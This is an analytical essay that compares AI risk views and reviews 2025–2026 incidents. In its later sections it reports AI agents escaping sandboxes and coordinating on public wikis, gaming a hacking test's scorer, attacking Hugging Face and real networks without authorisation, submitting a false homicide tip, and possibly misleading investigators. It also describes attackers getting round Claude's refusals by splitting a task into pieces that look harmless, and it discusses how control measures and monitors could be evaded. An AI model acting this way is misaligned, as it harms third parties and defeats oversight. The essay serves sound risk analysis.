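Two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027". In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and soon become superintelligent. In the worse of its two endings, they escape human control. Readers came to treat the two publications as opposites.

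The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the summer of 2025, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes their views on how fast AI can improve, how fast it will spread and how early to prepare for distant dangers. It also rejects the claims that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it, and that policymakers can set a risk aside by calling it speculative. These three claims bear directly on whether misuse is a greater danger than misalignment.

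Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They felt the critique mostly did not engage with their argument and declined to answer it point by point, so they replied to only some of its objections.

Most of the objections rest on a forecast of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project expects this to start within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because they think that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology and that a better design does not remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

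### Mozart and the tree shrew

Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale across species. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody, "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines", which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size has no single measure either, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, and weight is a poor measure of the size of a hot-air balloon. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

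This is a good reply to the claim that the concept is meaningless, but it does not show that anyone can build such a machine, or that the machine's intelligence would give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor cared more about the question of power.

The two sides use political forecasting to argue about whether superintelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that people already forecast political events nearly as accurately as chance allows. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the current human record. Someone writing in 1980 would presumably have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting statistically, and he later identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed ways of combining many people's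 predictions that beat individual forecasters. The Project does admit that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that people might be near the limit there.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this objection. They say they never thought the limit was biological or permanent, since better polls make elections easier to predict and AI can help people learn to forecast. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from enormous amounts of computation. A trained team with fairly simple tools can therefore extract almost all the useful information from the data, and AI has little room to do better.

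That is a plausible account of elections, but to rule out AI takeover this way, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show similar limits in hacking, scientific research and strategic planning. Those limits might still not rule it out. The AI Futures Project points out that even if superintelligence is impossible, people could face systems as capable as the brightest humans, running many times faster and in as many copies as someone chooses to make.

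### Spam filters and spies

The AI Futures Project agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on control. It considers such measures invaluable while AI is close to human level, because they gain time. In the better ending of "AI 2027", a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The Project also grants that controls "might work indefinitely" if AI stays minimally intelligent and unagentic. Someone who is sure that AI will remain a tool therefore agrees with the Project about control and disagrees only about the forecast.

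The Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why control would fail against more capable systems. In the joke, a good password and caution with strange emails will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal. But if your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, you will lose whatever you do, because it can replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. The Project thinks the defences in "AI as Normal Technology" are suited to ordinary criminals, and that a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad.

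In ordinary computer security, a company can assume that its spam filter is not working against it, that attackers will spend less than a state would, and that the law against hacking will remain in force even if a hacker escapes punishment. Intelligence agencies cannot assume that their staff are loyal, so they check for traitors as well as securing their computers. The Project compares alignment to those checks.

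The Project also argues that misalignment would undermine defences against attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI against AI-equipped attackers, but this fails if both sides' systems are misaligned. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection from the other's, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The Project concedes that defence might still be possible if only some AIs were misaligned. Even then, using AI to hold off terrorists and hackers depends on the defenders' AI doing what the defenders want.

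The guide contains no reply to the comparison with espionage. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that people can control AI without aligning it, and add that this requires no scientific breakthroughs. Their reason is that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills would face the same cap on each payment even if it made itself ten times as intelligent. This is true, but people and software enforce the cap, and a more intelligent system might find it easier to fool the people or break into the software.

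Somebody also has to set the limits. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 its owners released an update without checking how Grok would interpret an instruction to avoid political correctness, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. They took it down briefly, and after they restored it, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions such as hospitals, when the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study that found that even among doctors, 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

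Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that such figures mostly reflect mundane uses. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about doctors. But even if most users are careful, one company with a huge audience may not be, and how much its carelessness matters depends on how capable its AI is.

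### Calling a risk speculative

"AI as Normal Technology" classified catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, because research might yet show that the true risk is zero, but did not classify nuclear war as speculative. The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

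A forecaster could start from the historical record, which contains one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would rely on it alone. An estimate based only on that record would stay the same even if Vladimir Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war. For both nuclear war and AI, facts that nobody knows yet could be decisive, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AIs will behave like agents.

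The Project makes a similar complaint about systemic risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor rank above catastrophic ones. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect trust between people, and the effect may not be bad. If the lack of a model is a reason to discount misalignment, the same reasoning applies to the erosion of social trust.

The Project also argues that the distinction would be a bad guide to action even if it were sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast, even if they couldn't say exactly what would stop the virus. The growthers were right. The Project concludes that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure of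 being safe. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

COVID-19 is a single case, picked with hindsight, and earlier pandemics had given people some reason to expect another. But the objection succeeds without it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 showed that a risk can be large enough to take seriously even though it may later turn out to be zero.

The Project reads the essay as telling policymakers to ignore speculative risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor never said this explicitly. The guide neither corrects nor defends that reading, though it would have been a natural place to do so.

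### The joint statement

Members of the two camps met in July 2025 at a workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted a joint statement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 12 November in the magazine Asterisk. The other signatories were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027".

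The statement depends on its definition of strong AGI, or "humans in the cloud". The term refers to AI systems that learn, adapt to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

Both camps agree that until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology that mostly functions as a tool, and that industries hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. They also agree that strong AGI "developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology". They write that even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, if this happens within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all".

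Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models. They think it would take long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. If strong AGI arrives within a decade anyway, they accept that, in the words of the statement, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". If it arrives more gradually, they think their framework could remain helpful until then.

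Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within the decade. Their median estimates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, each two to four years later than when they published the scenario. All five signatories thought it would probably not come before 2029.

Both sides wrote that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but this expectation soon became outdated. A year later, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI can evidently stop being a mere tool well before it matches the best humans at everything. The "AI 2027" side had partly allowed for this in a footnote, saying that AI might cease to be a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

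The signatories agree that alignment, the problem of training AIs to behave in line with people's values and expectations, "has not been solved when it comes to current AI systems". They expect AIs to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests do not detect. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

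They disagree about what to do beyond that. Kapoor and Narayanan think other control mechanisms will help people manage the effects of AI whether or not researchers solve alignment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems but expect those mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

Both camps accept that misaligned AI already exists and would be dangerous with enough power. This view is very different from the claim that machines cannot have goals or will never want power.

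### A ranking that depends on a forecast

The signatories do not say where misuse ranks among the dangers of AI. But if strong AGI would end normal conditions, any ranking that assumes them holds only if strong AGI does not arrive soon.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose both camps agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% through misuse and 0.1% through misalignment if AI stays normal, and 3% and 15% if strong AGI arrives within a decade. The overall risk is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is.

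| Chance of strong AGI within a decade | Catastrophe through misuse | Catastrophe through misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 7.6% |

With these figures, someone who gives strong AGI a 2% chance ranks misuse first, while someone who agrees on everything else but gives it a 50% chance ranks misalignment first. The order changes at about 7%, so someone who ranks misuse first has to be quite confident that strong AGI is not close. Other figures would move that point, and someone who expected researchers to solve alignment in time might rank misuse first even at 50%.

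Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of this kind, but their ranking still depends on the forecast that AI will remain a tool. In the guide they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because people's choices will help decide whether AI remains a normal technology.

### Scientist AI

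Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further in his prescription and wants developers to design AI systems without independent goals.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition is pushing companies towards ever more autonomous agents, so they do not predict that AI will remain a tool. They think such agents could come to protect themselves and seek power whatever goal people gave them. They therefore propose Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. In their view, how much agency an AI system has can make the difference between "the dangerous competitor and the useful tool".

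Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, or ways of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that estimates the chance of rain has no preference about the weather. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances, and its makers could make it as intelligent as they liked.

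It would work roughly like this:

1. The training data keep claims apart from facts. If somebody has written online that AI will never surpass humans, the system learns that a person wrote this and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question.
2. A part of the system called the world model proposes theories of what caused the data. Theories get more weight if they fit the data well and if they are short.
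3. A user asks how likely a certain answer is. Another part, the inference machine, estimates the probability by averaging over the theories.
4. The system keeps no memory of the question, so the same question gets the same answer next time.

Training would reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, so the effects of its answers on the world could not improve its score. A chatbot that learns from people's approval, by contrast, is rewarded for pleasing them. A prediction can still influence events, for example if voters hear a forecast about an election. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

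Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that a theory might fit the data but also contain a hidden agenda. They think this is unlikely, because instructions for pursuing a secret goal would make the theory longer. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. But they say this threat needs more research.

If people build agents anyway, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose two theories of how the computer network behaves fit the data. The likelier theory has 70% of the weight and implies a 1% chance of serious harm from the patch, while the other has 30% and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. If the operator set the limit at 5%, the guardrail would block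 the patch. A system that considered only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the patch.

Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since otherwise the agent might find a way around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone with such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent at all. Customers would probably still use it because they want work done, and Scientist AI on its own only produces probabilities.

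This proposal is far more specific than the tool Karnofsky sketched in 2012, but it is still a plan. To develop the system, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building it in November 2026.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that under certain assumptions the chance of ending up with a dangerous system is at most *C* × *R*. To find *R*, they group all the systems that training could start from by how well they fit the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is reassuring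 only if both numbers are small, and so far there are only arguments that they are, because nobody has measured either in a working system. There is also no finished method yet for separating claims from facts in the training data.

### How people could misuse it

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio lists intentional misuse alongside loss of control among the dangers that LawZero's research should make less likely. But removing an AI's goals does not change what its users want, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse".

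They describe two ways in which people could misuse Scientist AI. One is to ask it harmful questions. A terrorist could ask how to design a biological weapon, and a government could ask how best to suppress the opposition. An honest system that understood the world better than any human expert would answer such questions very well.

People could also turn the tool into an agent, using a looping program much like the one Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues think somebody might do this for military or economic purposes, or by accident, and that it could lead to a loss of human control. In that case, misuse of a safe tool would recreate the problem the tool was meant to avoid.

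Their technical remedy is to have another copy of Scientist AI examine each question and answer, and to withhold any answer whose estimated risk is too high. This could work well as long as users have to go through the developer's servers, but it would not stop someone who had a copy of the model and could run it without the check. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that when anyone can download a model's weights, bad actors can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions.

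Bengio and colleagues conclude that technology alone cannot deal with these risks, and they also call for laws, regulation and international treaties. The 2026 proof does not help with them because it does not cover people who deliberately use an honest system to cause harm.

If every developer built only systems like Scientist AI, misuse would probably rank above misalignment, because people would have chosen not to build the more dangerous agents. Bengio and colleagues do not assume everyone will make this choice. They concentrate on loss of control because it could lead to human extinction, and they see global coordination as the only way to end the race to build agents. They also think humanity may one day need a safe superintelligent agent as a defense against a rogue one, which hostile people could create by converting a non-agentic AI.

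## November 2025 to December 2026: people using autonomous agents to attack

Bengio and colleagues worried that somebody might turn a harmless AI into an agent and then misuse it. By 2025 attackers didn't have to make the agent themselves, because companies were selling agents to the public. That September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had been using the agent to spy.

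The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

### A few minutes of human work

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A person picked each target. Claude explored the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found, and a person then decided whether it should break in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for humans in each hacking campaign.

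The operator's decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. Branwen's trading adviser was slow because a person had to approve every trade, but an operator who only has to check in every few hours can supervise many attacks at once.

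Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). By his account, attackers in March 2025 were still copying text out of a chatbot by hand, but six months later this group had an agent doing most of the work.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers claimed to be testing their clients' defences and gave Claude pieces of the job that looked harmless on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor had illustrated this weakness with phishing emails. Anthropic caught the group from its activity over time rather than from a single request, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested. It banned the accounts and warned the victims, but the group had already stolen data.

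### What outside experts disputed

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Kevin Beaumont complained that the attackers had used ordinary techniques that existing defences can detect, and that the report contained no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared those traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited the company for disclosing the attack, but pointed out that nobody outside it knew which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

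The 80 to 90% figure drew the most doubt. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls the operation a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and says existing software could have achieved similar savings. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it, because it had said the AI made thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second.

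Some of the doubts came from Anthropic's own account, which said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The estimate of human effort also seems to leave out a lot of preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the system that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part.

Whether the AI did 50% or 90% of the work affects how many attacks to expect, although Live Science concludes that the difference hardly matters because either would make such attacks easier. If people's time limits a group, and AI does a share *s* of the work, the group can take on 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. That is ten times as much at 90%, which matches Klein's estimate, but only twice as much at 50%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check which figure is closer. Critics mostly disputed the degree of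 automation, and few denied that an agent had done a substantial part of the work.

Anthropic could also see only the attackers who used Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American company's closely watched model when they could have built their own system in private. She wondered whether they wanted people to notice.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

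In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared it would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to defenders instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

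Glasswing combined nonproliferation and resilience, the two policies that Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted. It restricted the model to gain time and used that time to make repairs.

In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

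Repairs were slower. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The table shows the progress made on their most serious flaws by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security researchers had checked it | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
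| The flaw was real and they confirmed the rating | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers about a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Only about one in seven had a fix, though Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes. Some of the delay was normal, since maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic concluded that defenders were now held back by checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Attackers only need to find a flaw and exploit it, so they have the advantage until repairs catch up.

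In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic piece of public relations. He complained that almost nothing had been patched, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the totals. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. There is some independent evidence against this claim, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

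In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The evidence so far supports that forecast. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation in every completed run. The simulation had stronger security, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

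The restriction therefore seems to have given defenders several extra months, about as long as Narayanan and Kapoor thought such measures could delay anyone. How much this helped depended on how many flaws people fixed in the meantime.

Anthropic said it held the model back because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing it. People who think AI will never have aims of its own can accept this reason, because it would apply even to a model that always did exactly what its user wanted.

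### The autumn of 2026

For months, the expected wave of attacks did not come. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. He was reporting a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could.

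On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals first developed such software to test their own defences. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited. The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

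The NCSC added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences work whether a person or a machine is attacking. But AI could still add substantially to the danger. A forgotten password or an unprotected server might once have gone unnoticed for years, and the NCSC says an agent can find such a weakness in minutes. Although the organisation is responsible for the weakness, it might never have been attacked without the agent.

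Japan has the most striking figures. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the data privacy regulator's count of reported break-ins:

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. It is uncertain how much of this increase AI caused. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but Xinhua's account of the same data does not mention AI. Companies may also have looked harder for break-ins, or reported them more readily, once other companies were in the news. But the timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain.

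The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been using AI agents against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning refers to "SI-enabled campaigns", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a Trump administration order tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI was describing ordinary AI agents, not superintelligence as this report uses the term.

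The warning did not include victims' names or a count of incidents. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA did not say how many of these were successful break-ins, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

Private companies have published more detail. CrowdStrike, a security firm, linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, including several foreign ministries, to a group based in China. The attackers got far enough to plant malicious software at nine of them. Microsoft described another group with ties to the Chinese state whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' areas of a cloud service. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first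 targeting an organisation. Most attempts evidently fail, but a low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker when each attempt takes little money or effort, as with phishing emails.

Both groups used ARTEX, an open-source program that attackers had adopted within weeks of its release in July. The hosting site GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. By late November, a count of ARTEX control pages visible on the internet had reached 8,427, and 7,596 of them had first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and defenders, but the count still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that nobody can recall software once people have downloaded it.

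### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological misuse comes from tests, not incidents. The RAND exercise supported Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bioterror is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, but it used chatbots from 2023. In tests reported in the International AI Safety Report 2026, companies could not rule out that their 2025 models would give novices meaningful help. This doesn't show that the models would give such help, but it means nobody can safely assume the claim still holds.

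### What is left for the attacker to do

The attackers of 2025 and 2026 gained most from their software's ability to act as an agent. It split a goal into steps, chose each step based on the results of the last one, and worked on many targets at once. So although the misuse-first argument starts from doubt about AI agents, serious misuse does not depend on AI remaining a tool, and agents increase it.

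These agents pursued their users' aims, so someone who doubts only that AI will have aims of its own can accept all of this evidence. The documented attacks also fell well short of catastrophe and were mostly spying and data theft. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but this is a judgement about what might happen.

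The attacker's part has meanwhile become smaller. In the 2025 campaign, people built the system, chose the targets, checked the results and approved the main steps. A year later, attackers could download a system someone else had built. The Hacker News reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. But AISI's tests suggest that the best models can work without oversight, at least in a simulated network and with their safeguards off. An attacker who can tolerate some mistakes could skip the checks and approvals and only choose the target.

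That choice still makes the attack misuse, because the intention to do harm comes from a person. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will change how fast and how widely hostile groups operate, but not what they want. But an agent can supply the skill that most people with such intentions lack, which weakens Pinker's case for calm. An attack that needs one person instead of ten also involves fewer people who might refuse, make a mistake or inform the police.

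An attacker who only chooses the target also has less control over the attack, because the agent decides which systems to enter along the way and could enter some the attacker never had in mind. Agents can also enter unintended systems when there is no attacker. Martin notes that, in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during the companies' security tests.

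## May to October 2026: agents that broke rules with no malicious user

Researchers call it a loss-of-control incident when AI agents act outside what their operators authorised. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed such incidents, and outside researchers exposed another. The operators were testing or training the agents, and none wanted them to harm anybody.

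### An abandoned wiki

One group of OpenAI's agents was working on a test with controlled access to the web. OpenAI did not intend them to write anything there. tbreak reports that they first tried to edit a cluster of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began writing to one another, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the test as a web research benchmark, while Ars Technica thought it was probably a test of hacking ability.

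The known harm was slight because hardly anyone still used the site, but some messages were about how to attack it and impersonate its moderators. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used in the same way, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, so that it could measure the most the models could do. It also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

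Many of the tasks had no proper solution. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest account of what followed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI's offices along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI.

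1. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service from which all the agents downloaded software. Other agents found it and replied.
2. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything.
3. They held it back because they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. They began looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate.
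4. Some of them got onto the internet. On 10 July one found working login details for Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and data. The agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.
5. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

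The agents ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's live dataset service, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

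One weakness of METR's account is that it relies on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used the model to read most of the material. METR says it cannot rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found errors, but nothing deliberately misleading.

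### A simulated network and a police website

AISI had a similar problem the week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. AISI also hadn't told the agents explicitly what they must not do online, according to Out-Law.

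In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Anthropic found that its models had got into other organisations' systems on four occasions, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believed what it was told would have had some reason to treat a stranger's network as part of the exercise.

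The case that drew the most public anger was a false tip to police, and it involved no hacking. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

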